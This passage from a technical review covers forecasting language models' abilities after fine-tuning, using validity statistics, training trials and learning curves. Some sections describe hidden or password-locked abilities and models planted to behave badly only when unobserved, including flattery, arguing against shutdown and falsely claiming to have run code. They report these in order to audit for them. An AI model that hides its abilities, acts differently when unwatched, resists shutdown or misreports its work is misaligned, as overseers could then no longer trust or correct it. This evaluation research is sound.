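Training on part of a subject often recovered hidden ability in the rest of it, which is encouraging for evaluators. Examples from one area of mathematics worked about as well as examples from all of it, although results on MMLU varied by subject. But examples from a subject in which the researchers had hidden no ability did little to recover abilities hidden in other subjects.

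*The Elicitation Game* found that only fine-tuning recovered a hidden coding ability. Its results also suggest that combining methods recovers more than using each one alone, and it recommends fine-tuning where possible.

Failures like these can make a battery look valid when it is not. Suppose two models both score 20% before fine-tuning, but one has a hidden ability that would take it to 80% with good training examples. If the evaluators train both on poor examples, both may reach 25%. If the battery predicted 25% for each model, the study would count both forecasts as correct, although one is 55 points too low.

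Real models may be harder to unlock than those in the experiments. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that the hidden ability may have been easier to recover because its researchers had first trained the models to do the tasks well. They also did not try to make the models resist fine-tuning, which a developer with something to hide might do.

### Designing a cleaner study

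A validity study should give every model the same tuning budget, meaning the same amount of data and the same number of attempts to find good settings. The settings themselves can differ, because a learning rate that suits one model may ruin another. The budget also has to be large enough to remove differences in how much practice the models have already had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked that their training settings did not systematically favour the older models, which is a useful precaution whenever one group gains much more than another. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a particular model could become should go beyond the common budget, but should exclude any extra runs from the validity coefficient.

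The people who fine-tune the models should not know the battery scores. The eCFR text sets out the same precaution for employees, so that test scores do not influence the judgments used as criteria. The US Army Air Forces took it in their wartime trial by keeping stanines out of pilots' service records. Hiding the scores is less effective with language models, because a model's name and size reveal roughly how good it is. Evaluators can reduce the problem by fixing the training procedure and stopping rule before anyone sees a direct score, and by having a program carry them out. Graders are easier to blind because they need to see only the answers.

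The battery, the fine-tuning data and the final test should also draw their questions from separate sources. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in tests, points out that splitting one collection at random can leak information when samples from a common source end up on both sides. Searching for identical text does not catch paraphrased questions, so a check for overlap should also cover meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Evaluators could run the same check between the battery and the final test, and use a different format for each. The fine-tuning data can still share the final test's format, so that every model gets practice with it.

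Finally, researchers should report failed runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, asks its staff to report negative as well as positive results. If a study leaves out models that fine-tuning did not improve, readers cannot tell whether the battery would have predicted those failures.

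## Incremental validity: what one more test adds

A battery can have a high validity coefficient against a sound criterion and still be redundant. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.8 with fine-tuned scores. If an evaluator could predict those fine-tuned scores almost as well from the computing power used to train each model, running the battery adds little. Psychologists therefore also look at a test's incremental validity, which is how much it improves prediction beyond the predictors already in use.

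The usual measure is the rise in R², the share of the variance in the criterion that a regression explains. With one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation. With two, it is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two tests' correlations with the criterion and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.8 and 0.7 with fine-tuned scores and at 0.8 with each other. R² is 0.64 with the first test alone and 0.65 with both. The second test adds only 0.01, although it would explain 0.49 by itself. If fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, adding the test reduces the standard deviation of the forecast errors from 9.0 to 8.9 points.

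The gain from the second test is

gain = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁r₁₂ is the correlation the second test would have with the criterion if it had no predictive value beyond what it shares with the first. Here that is 0.64, so a second test with an actual correlation of 0.70 adds little. A weaker test could add more if it overlapped less with the first. For example, one that correlates at 0.5 with the criterion and 0.3 with the first test would add 0.07.

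How much a test adds also depends on the order of entry, because anything both tests predict is counted toward the one entered first. If the second test had been entered first, the other would have added 0.16.

### General and specific abilities in military training

The closest human parallel comes from the US Air Force. In 1991, Malcolm Ree and James Earles published *Predicting Training Success: Not Much More Than g*. They used about 78,000 recruits' scores on the ASVAB, the aptitude battery for applicants to the US armed forces, and the recruits' later results in 82 training courses. They treated the first principal component of the test scores as general ability and the remaining components as specific abilities, then compared predictions from the first component alone with predictions from all of them.

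The specific abilities raised the multiple correlation (the square root of R²) by only about 0.02 on average. A rise from 0.76 to 0.78, for example, adds 0.03 to R². Murphy (2017) argues in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* that such results led researchers to give up on specific abilities too early.

Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, object to both the tests and the method. The ASVAB mostly measures abilities that correlate strongly with general ability, so those abilities had little chance of improving predictions beyond what general ability provides. The first principal component also includes some of what is unique to each test, so some of the specific abilities' contribution is credited to general ability.

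Their own meta-analysis covered a wider range of abilities. General ability alone explained 12% of the variance in training performance. Adding six narrower abilities, including general knowledge, processing speed and visual processing, raised this to 45%. Abilities that overlapped less with general ability tended to add more. Whether an ability matched the tasks of the job made no significant difference to how well it predicted performance.

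The gain of 0.33 is probably too high. In the full regression, the weight on general ability fell from 0.34 to −1.08. Taken literally, this means people with more general ability do much worse in training than others with the same narrow abilities. Nye and colleagues attribute the negative weight at least partly to overlap among the predictors, since general ability correlated at 0.85 with quantitative knowledge. They also took the correlations from many separate studies, and small inconsistencies between studies have large effects when predictors overlap this much. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, brought the weight on general ability to about zero, while general knowledge and processing speed remained useful. There is therefore better evidence that narrow abilities add something than there is for the size of the gain.

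The increment also varies from job to job. Burgoyne and colleagues (2025) gave tests of attention control to US Navy trainees. Among student air traffic controllers, these tests explained an additional 9.1% of the variance in academic performance beyond the other predictors, compared with 5.2% for the military's standard qualification test. They added little for student pilots, and the gain was not statistically significant. The samples were fairly small, so these percentages are rough.

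To extend a battery of language model tests, an evaluator should therefore look for tests that overlap little with the existing ones, which rules out most of the popular benchmarks.

### How noisy tests create false increments

A second test can improve a forecast without measuring anything new. Suppose two tests measure the same factor, the factor correlates at 0.9 with fine-tuned scores, and each test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that chance accounts for 20% of the variance in its scores. One test alone predicts fine-tuned scores with an R² of 0.65, and the two together with an R² of 0.72. The second test adds 0.07 only because averaging two noisy measurements cancels some of the noise. Adding more questions to the first test would have produced the same improvement, so the improvement is not evidence that the second test measures a different ability.

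Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate this in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* with simulated data in which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to add to the prediction of deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

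Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because they make even a spurious increment statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two tests of a single factor that correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. Each test has a reliability of 0.8. With 300 people, researchers would wrongly conclude more than 65% of the time that the tests measure two separate things.

They also found that false increments were most common when reliability was moderate. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, show that this pattern depends on assuming that both measures are equally unreliable. If only the control variable becomes less reliable, the false increment grows steadily. An evaluator should therefore measure the baseline predictors especially carefully.

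Structural equation models partly solve this problem, because they estimate the underlying factors and the measurement error together. Westfall and Yarkoni applied one to 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' measures of extraversion each appeared to improve the prediction of many behaviours. In the structural model they almost never did, which makes sense if both measure the same trait. When a study has only one measure of each factor, researchers have to assume a value for its reliability and should check how the result changes with other values.

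For language models, this problem is worst when the models are similar, because random error then matters more. A battery might seem to add predictive power to a general benchmark only because the benchmark has too few questions.

### Small samples and suppressors

R² never falls when a predictor joins a regression, even if the predictor is random. With 30 models, eight random predictors would produce an average R² of 0.28. The usual correction is

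adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of models and k the number of predictors. An R² of 0.70 from 30 models and eight predictors adjusts to 0.59. A ninth predictor made of random numbers would add 0.014 to the unadjusted R² on average, which is more than the useful second test added in the example at the start.

The correction assumes that the models are independent and that the researchers chose their predictors in advance. It doesn't account for similarities between related models or for tests the researchers tried and dropped. If the 30 models came from six families with nearly identical members, five predictors could fit all the scores almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting the scores of a seventh family.

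Another problem is the suppressor, a predictor that has no correlation with the criterion but improves the forecast by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor. Suppose a multiple-choice test correlates at 0.6 with fine-tuned scores. Skill at the multiple-choice format, measured with very easy questions, correlates at 0.5 with the test but at zero with fine-tuned scores. Adding the format measure raises R² from 0.36 to 0.48. The measure gets a negative weight, so the regression in effect subtracts the advantage some models gained from practice with the format. A researcher who screened predictors one at a time would have discarded the format measure.

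Whether a model has had instruction tuning could be a useful suppressor for perplexity, because it would let the regression correct for the perplexity that such tuning adds. But suppressors can fail in a new family of models, where skill at the format might be correlated with real ability and subtracting it would make the forecasts worse. Negative weights can also arise from chance or heavy overlap between predictors, so a suppressor should stay in the equation only if it improves forecasts for models not used in the fitting.

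### Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared many ways to predict which problems a given model will improve on with further training, rather than which model will improve most. The two base models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each have 1.5 billion parameters. The first had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and the second is specialized for mathematics.

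Duan collected eight further-trained versions (checkpoints) of the DeepSeek model and ten of the Qwen model. Sixteen were public, nearly all trained with reinforcement learning. Duan trained the other two to imitate one of the public checkpoints. Duan tested the models on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems, after removing those that matched problems in several public training sets. Each base model tried most problems 256 times, and each further-trained model tried them 64 times.

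The analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts. The DeepSeek model had 156 such problems and the Qwen model had 249. The Qwen count excludes problems on which the model often failed to give a final answer, which Duan removed because training might only have fixed the format. The outcome was the gain, or the rise in the share of correct attempts.

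Some of each gain is particular to one training run, and no measure of the base model could predict that part. Duan therefore estimated how high a correlation was possible. The method splits the runs into two halves, averages the gains on each problem within each half and correlates the two sets of averages. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all runs is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

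and the highest correlation that a predictor could be expected to reach is √R, the noise ceiling. If the halves correlate at 0.68, for example, R is 0.81 and the noise ceiling is 0.90. A predictor that correlates at 0.45 with the average gains then captures 0.45² / 0.81, or 25%, of the variance that anyone could predict.

The noise ceiling was about 0.9 for both models, even when Duan used only runs from unrelated groups, so different training runs of the same model tended to improve performance on the same problems. The gains differed more between the two base models. On 152 problems that both could sometimes solve, their average gains correlated at only 0.25.

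The table shows how well several measures taken before training correlated with the average gain. The likelihood measures record the probability that the base model assigns to correct solutions written by a larger model with seven billion parameters.

| Measure before training | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood of the solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
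| Likelihood of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the model's top 16 choices | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All measures combined by ridge regression | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on the same problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The base model's pass rate, which is its average pass@1 (the simplest case of pass@k), was a poor predictor. The larger model's pass rate was the best predictor for both models, and adding all the other measures did not improve the prediction. It still captured only 30% of the predictable variance for the DeepSeek model and 24% for the Qwen model.

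Range restriction doesn't seem to explain the weak result for pass rate. These problems all had pass rates near zero, but the correlation was no better among problems that the DeepSeek model solved between about 10% and 50% of the time. Above 50% it was −0.79, because problems the model already solved left little room for improvement.

The choice of outcome mattered more. When Duan used accuracy after training instead of the gain, the same measures captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variance. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it includes what the model could already do. A battery that predicts fine-tuned scores well may therefore be much worse at predicting the gain.

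The best predictor of a new training run's gains was an earlier run. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from a single checkpoint of a different lineage.

| Predictor of a held-out run's gains | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best single measure of the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All measures combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

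The checkpoint beat the best measure of the base model for 17 of the 18 runs. But part of this advantage was an artefact. Both the checkpoint's gain and the new run's gain subtract the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, so an error in that estimate makes the two gains look more alike. When Duan used separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlation fell to 0.37 for the DeepSeek model and 0.28 for the Qwen model. It still beat the other predictors, but by much less.

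This is fairly strong evidence that a model's response to training depends on features that its direct scores and likelihoods mostly don't capture. But the study covers only two small models and one subject, and it leaves out problems that a base model never solved, where the model would have to learn the most from training. Predicting gains on single problems may also be harder than predicting a model's average score, because averaging cancels out many differences between problems. Popular open models often have public checkpoints that an evaluator could use, but a developer testing an unreleased model would have to train its own.

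*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports more success at predicting the results of whole training runs, in which models go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A higher score after the first stage did not always lead to a higher score after the second. For instance, training only on short examples sometimes improved the earlier score but often led to a worse final one. Predicting the final score from other measures taken before reinforcement learning raised R² by up to 0.5, partly because the earlier score could be such a poor predictor.

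### The baseline a battery has to beat

Improving on a weak baseline shows little, so a proposed battery should improve on predictions from three measures that an evaluator can often get easily: the amount of computing power used in pretraining, perplexity, and the score on one general benchmark.

Computing power belongs in the baseline because much of the variation between models follows from scale. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Among the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, pretraining compute explained 95% of the variance in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, so no battery of tests could have added more than 0.05 to R².

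Perplexity can reflect what a model learned from its training data as well as its size. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) treats it as the link between a model's exposure to a skill and its benchmark performance, since high perplexity on a text suggests that the material is unfamiliar to the model. The correlation of about 0.94 for Zhang and colleagues' base models gives an R² of about 0.88, which would leave about 12% of the variance for everything else. The general benchmark covers what instruction tuning and other later training added, which perplexity can miss.

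*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to this kind of comparison. It uses 96 configurations of recent models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks for agents. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks and tested every prediction on configurations left out of the fitting.

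| Predictors | R² on left-out configurations |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.800 |

Using three factors instead of a plain average added about 0.04. Adding details of the model then made the forecasts slightly worse, which can happen when the test cases were left out of the fitting. The gain from three factors held for two kinds of linear regression but reversed for two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The gain also held when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, but models from the same developer could still have been in both the fitting and test groups.

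In this study, the average alone predicted most of what a set of benchmarks could predict. But the study predicted a direct score on another benchmark, so it does not show how much a set of tests would add to a forecast of fine-tuned scores. Zeng and colleagues' learned combination did forecast results after fine-tuning, but only for variants of one model.

### A regression that would test it

The test needs two regressions on the same models. The baseline regression is

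F = b₀ + b₁ log C + b₂P + b₃G + error

Here F is the fine-tuned score on the chosen task, C is pretraining compute, P is perplexity in bits per byte on recent text, and G is the score on the general benchmark. The full regression adds the battery:

F = b₀ + b₁ log C + b₂P + b₃G + b₄T₁ + b₅T₂ + … + error

The T terms are the scores on the battery's tests. The study would then go through these steps:

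1. Set aside one whole family of models, including every fine-tuned or instruction-tuned descendant.
2. Fit both regressions to the remaining families.
3. Forecast the fine-tuned scores of the family set aside.
4. Repeat until every family has had its turn, and collect the forecast errors.
5. Calculate R² for each regression from these errors, and subtract the baseline's R² from that of the full regression.

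For each regression,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the other families' average)

Unlike ordinary R², this measure can be negative, and it can fall when researchers add a predictor, so a useless battery will tend to lower it. Any choice that depends on fine-tuned scores, such as which tests to include, has to use only the families in the fitting group. If the researchers first reduce the battery to one or two components, which would be sensible with few models, that step also has to use only those families.

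A study should estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole model families. Six families would give a very wide interval, so a convincing study probably needs 20 or more. Developers of commercial models often keep their training compute secret. Release date could replace it, and explained about half the variance in the leading factor in Zhu's data, but it may work poorly for models released together.

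A further comparison would show whether the battery measures anything new. The researchers could add a second set of questions from the general benchmark, the same size as the battery, to the baseline. If this improves the forecasts as much as the battery does, the battery has probably only reduced noise.

A first version would require little new fine-tuning because Zhang and colleagues already have most of the measurements it needs. Five of their 24 benchmarks could serve as the battery, a sixth as the general benchmark and the other 18 as criteria. It would be a pilot study because there are only six families.

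How large the increment needs to be depends on the decision. If fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the battery raises R² from 0.85 to 0.88, the standard deviation of the forecast errors falls from 5.8 to 5.2 points. That reduction may not justify running many more tests on every model.

But R² averages over all the models in a study, so a test can greatly improve the forecasts for a few models and barely raise R². Suppose one model in a collection of 100 had a subject filtered out of its training data, so the baseline overestimates its fine-tuned score in that subject by 20 points. A test that corrected this error and changed no other forecast would add less than 0.02 to R². Researchers should therefore include some filtered and unlearned models in the study and report the forecast errors for those models separately.

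## Short training trials as predictors

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model only a little can train it briefly on the task and use its early progress to forecast the rest, instead of relying on direct scores. Employers do something similar when a job needs skills that applicants do not have yet.

### Trainability tests

In an ordinary work sample test, applicants do part of the job, so it suits people who already have the skills. In a trainability test, applicants first learn a small part of the job and are then scored on how well they do it. QIC-WD's *Work Sample Tests* (2020), a research summary for child welfare agencies, cites a 1989 meta-analysis by Robertson and Downs, who found that trainability tests strongly predict success in training. The tests work best when the task closely resembles what trainees will later do.

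*Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* explains that psychologists distinguish signs from samples. A sign is a trait related to the behaviour being predicted, such as intelligence, and a sample is a piece of the behaviour itself. For predictions of what a model could learn, a direct score is a sign and a short training run is a sample.

Samples of learning do not always predict better than ordinary tests. Pajo (1987), in *Trainability Assessments and Work Samples*, randomly assigned 89 typing students to a trainability test or an ordinary typing test, then compared their scores with their grades in a later class test. Both tests predicted the grades, but the number of errors on the ordinary test was the best predictor. The tutors had little experience of giving trainability tests, which may have made those tests less predictive. With about 45 students in each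 group, chance could also explain the result.

*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) found that ability measures tend to predict performance less well the further ahead it lies. A trainability test covers only the start of learning, so it probably predicts the first weeks of a course better than performance years later.

### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used small training runs to forecast what larger models would do. On some tasks, models score at chance until they reach a certain strength, and only then start to improve, a pattern known as emergence. Snell and colleagues describe it with a line that has an elbow:

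score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, which is lower for stronger models. E is the loss at which scores start to rise, B is the score at chance, and A is how steeply scores rise once loss falls below E.

Fine-tuning on the task moves the elbow, so that weaker models also beat chance. The more examples they train on (D), the further it moves:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Suppose k is 0.1, α is 1 and C is 1.6. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, a model needs a loss below about 1.76 to beat chance. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, a loss below 2.45 is enough.

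The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect checkpoints from the training of a small model. Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA 3B, whose checkpoints all scored near chance when prompted.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on subsets of the task's training data, some with only a few hundred examples.
3. Fit A, B, k, α and C together to all the scores, giving more weight to the smaller subsets.
4. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate E, the elbow without fine-tuning.
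5. Compare this with the elbow that larger models actually show, in this case the 7B and 13B versions.

The predicted elbow was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four benchmarks tested. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.1 nats changes perplexity by about 10%. Snell and colleagues also measured how far ahead the method worked by leaving out the later checkpoints. On MMLU, the first models to beat chance had used 4.3 times as much computing power as the best model the forecast required. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 on two language tasks, CoLA and CommonsenseQA.

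Researchers have since tried the method on harder tasks, with less conclusive results. Snell and colleagues forecast that the LLaMA 2 series would start to solve APPS, a set of difficult coding problems, at about 325 billion parameters. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the method to SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, using two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

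All this is the reverse of forecasting what fine-tuning will do to a given model. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models to learn how stronger ones would do without fine-tuning. We can turn the equation round, though, and ask how much data would bring a model with a known loss up to its elbow:

D = exp(((L − C) / k)^(1/α))

With the numbers above, a model with a loss of 2.2 would need about 400 examples to start scoring above chance. But Snell and colleagues tested the equation only for extrapolating down to a few examples, not up to more data. The equation also doesn't predict how high scores will go after that point.

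They also found that checkpoints of different sizes but equal pretraining loss responded to fine-tuning in much the same way. This finding is easier to apply, since a developer could fine-tune small models from the same series to learn how a large one is likely to respond. This should work only if the models had the same kind of training data. A small model trained on unfiltered data would be a poor guide to a large one whose developer had removed biology from the training data.

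### Extrapolating one model's learning curve

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model itself on a small part of the data and extrapolate its learning curve. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, did this for 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subsets of 200 to 1.6 million examples from FLAN (mixed instructions), WMT19 (English-to-Chinese translation) and Gigaword (summarization).

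Earlier scaling laws imply that loss falls along a line that is straight or flattens out when both axes are logarithmic. Lin and colleagues found that it often falls slowly at first and then faster, before settling into a nearly straight line. Their law allows for this slow start:

L(D) = B / (P + D^β) + E

Here L is the loss after fine-tuning on D examples, and E is the loss the model would approach with unlimited data. P, the pre-learned data size, represents how much of the task the model knew before fine-tuning. B and β set how far and how fast the loss falls.

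The law shows how a short trial can mislead. Suppose two models both have β = 0.5 and B = 100. The first starts with more knowledge (P = 50, compared with 25), but the second has the lower final loss (E = 1.0, compared with 1.5).

| Examples | Loss of first model | Loss of second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| 400 | 2.93 | 3.22 |
| 10,000 | 2.17 | 1.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.60 | 1.10 |

The first model would do better on both a direct test and a trial on 400 examples. But the second model's loss is falling much faster, which an evaluator can see by comparing trials of different sizes.

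Lin and colleagues therefore fine-tune a model on the largest subset their compute allows, then on half of it, a quarter and so on. They stop when a result departs from the straight line through the earlier ones, which suggests they have reached the slow start. They then extend the line to the full data. The table shows how well several predictors correlate with performance after full fine-tuning.

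| Predictor | FLAN | WMT19 | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score on the task | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Model size | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Result of training on 1/512 of the data | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Extrapolation from 1/512 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Result of training on 1/8 of the data | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Extrapolation from 1/8 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Extrapolating from a trial's result was always better than using the result directly, and the advantage was greatest for small trials. The correlations fell as the trials got shorter, much as the validity of human tests falls with time. The correlations for FLAN fell the most, probably because it is the hardest of the three and many models were still in the slow initial phase.

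Direct scores were more useful for choosing a single model than these correlations suggest. The model with the best direct score ended up 71% to 85% of the way from the worst model to the best. Choosing the model by extrapolating from 1/512 of the data raised this to between 91% and 99%.

This study measured the outcome as loss per token, which is not quite comparable between models that split text differently. The same distortion affects a model's trial and its final result, so it may have raised the correlations between them.

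Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, predict scores directly, but for different training runs of the same model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different data and settings, and measured its accuracy on MMLU after each run. For each run, they recorded 14 features of the data, such as the share of near-duplicates, and 10 features of the first 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss fell. They then trained a program based on decision trees to predict the final score from these features.

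| Method | Typical error, in points | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the line of early loss | 7.43 | 33% |
| Features of the data only | 3.50 | 49% |
| Features of the first 100 steps only | 3.38 | 56% |
| Results from smaller models | 2.11 | 86% |
| Both sets of features | 1.47 | 95% |

Predictions made by extending the early loss could correlate at 0.90 with final scores and still miss by more than seven points because the scores varied widely. Only 44% of the 370 test runs ended above 50% on MMLU, and 3% ended above 70%, so much of the method's success probably comes from spotting runs that go wrong. In one example, the program correctly predicted a very low score. Cleaning the data and lowering the learning rate then raised the score from 20% to 49%.

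Somebody trying to get a dangerous skill out of a model would fix or drop such runs, so an evaluator cares more about the best runs, where the method was less reliable. It predicted scores above 70% for 8.8% of the runs, about three times as many as reached that level, and still failed to predict 16% of the runs that did.

The program must also be trained on full runs of the model being tested. When it had only 400 runs of Llama-3-8B, the typical error was 5.02 points. An evaluator with a new model and no past runs could not use the method without first doing the fine-tuning it is meant to avoid.

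### Comparing how easily models learn

A short training trial can be useful even if it doesn't forecast a score. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately make the training weak and check which models still learn a behaviour. This is close to the idea behind excess description length, that bringing out something already in a model takes less information than teaching the model something new.

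In one method, researchers train a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour, but let the training change only a random fraction of an adapter's parameters. Another language model rates how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The researchers divide this rating by the rating the model gets when training can change all of the adapter's parameters. They then compare the ratio with that of control models thought not to have the behaviour, or with the same model's ratio for other behaviours.

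In the first experiment, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another argued against being shut down. None of the ten kinds of prompting attack distinguished these models from controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five. Comparing behaviours within each model, without control models, identified four of the five.

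The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, though it took a large search to find prompts that trigger this. Training 5% of the adapter brought the behaviour to 64% of the level reached with the whole adapter. For two behaviours that the search had not found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

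The best fraction of parameters was between 3% and 10% for most of the planted behaviours, but a tendency to leave tasks unfinished needed 10% to 50%. With too few parameters no model learned anything, and with too many the controls learned the behaviour too. An auditor who tries many fractions and picks the one with the widest gap will sometimes find a gap by chance. Kane and colleagues do not estimate how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

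All these models could produce the behaviours and differed in how readily they did so, which is different from lacking a skill. Still, the comparison may well work for skills. A 50-step trial would have distinguished the unlearned and filtered models in *Beyond Data Filtering*, although it would not have shown that the filtered model would catch up.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Short training trials have the clearest advantage over direct testing when models score at chance. Snell and colleagues' checkpoints were nearly indistinguishable when prompted, but fine-tuning showed which were closer to learning the task. A trial should also help when a developer may have hidden an ability or when models have had different amounts of practice.

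The evidence that trials predict better than a battery of tests is weaker. Lin and colleagues compared their trials with model size and one direct score, not with several tests. For the base models that Zhang and colleagues studied, perplexity on ordinary text predicted the ranking of fine-tuned scores well, and measuring it required no training. A fair comparison would add the trial's result to a regression that already includes computing power, perplexity and the battery's scores. The trial would probably improve predictions most for unusual models, such as filtered ones.

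Short trials take little compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so compute is proportional to the amount of data. If the largest trial uses a fraction γ of the data and each later trial uses half as much as the one before, the whole series takes less than 2γ of the compute for full fine-tuning. For O'Brien and colleagues' 17-hour fine-tuning, a series starting at 1/64 of the data would take roughly half an hour per model.

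Preparing a trial takes more work than running it. Pajo points out that employers must design and validate a work sample for each job, whereas they can buy written tests off the shelf. Similarly, a training trial covers only one task, while one battery of tests can cover many. Evaluators also need access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and for a dangerous task they must handle harmful training data.

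### Where trials fail

Evaluators may have no training data for some tasks, such as a new kind of attack, because worked examples don't exist or the people who wrote them keep them secret. Evaluators can run the trial on a related harmless task instead, but Robertson and Downs' finding about human tests suggests that the prediction will get worse the less the two tasks resemble each other. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may help agents less, because agents have to combine many skills.

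Short trials can also miss gains that come suddenly and late. In the example with k = 0.1, the model with a loss of 2.2 would score at chance after 50, 100 and 200 examples, then start to improve at about 400. An evaluator who stopped at 200 would see no progress and predict that more examples wouldn't help. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy can reveal progress earlier, but Snell and colleagues still found an elbow with this measure on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

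Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, analyse how long a trial needs to be. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into a part that no trial can remove and a part that shrinks as the trial gets longer:

error ≈ floor + K × c^(−s)

Here c is the number of training steps in the trial, and K and s depend on the task. If s is 1, doubling the number of steps halves the removable part, but if s is 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many steps.

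The researchers did 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each task at each trial length and measured how much the results varied. This variation is only a stand-in for forecast error, but it differed clearly between tasks. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, a few training steps were enough. On GSM8K, training often went through long plateaus, so short trials gave unstable predictions. For tasks with unreliable labels, the minimum variation was so high that longer trials hardly helped.

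The formula describes training once progress is steady, and Luo, Wang and Tang warn that it may not fit abrupt changes early in training. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a flat curve will stay flat, particularly on reasoning tasks.

Finally, a trial predicts only the result of more training by the same method. In Lin and colleagues' law, E is the loss a model would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. Better data or a better method might bring the loss below E. A supervised trial would have predicted too low a score for the model that Morris and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. Evaluators can run trials with several methods and extrapolate from the most successful, but they cannot try a method invented after the model's release.

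## Repeated sampling as a predictor of reinforcement learning gains

An evaluator may be able to forecast the gains from reinforcement learning without training the model, by giving it many attempts at each problem and counting the successes. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts scores almost the same on an ordinary test as one that never solves it. But reinforcement learning can make the first model's rare successes common by rewarding them, while the second model has no successes to reward.

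### Why training needs an occasional success

Most of the studies in this section use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model answers each problem several times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The program then calculates the answer's advantage over the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

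Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

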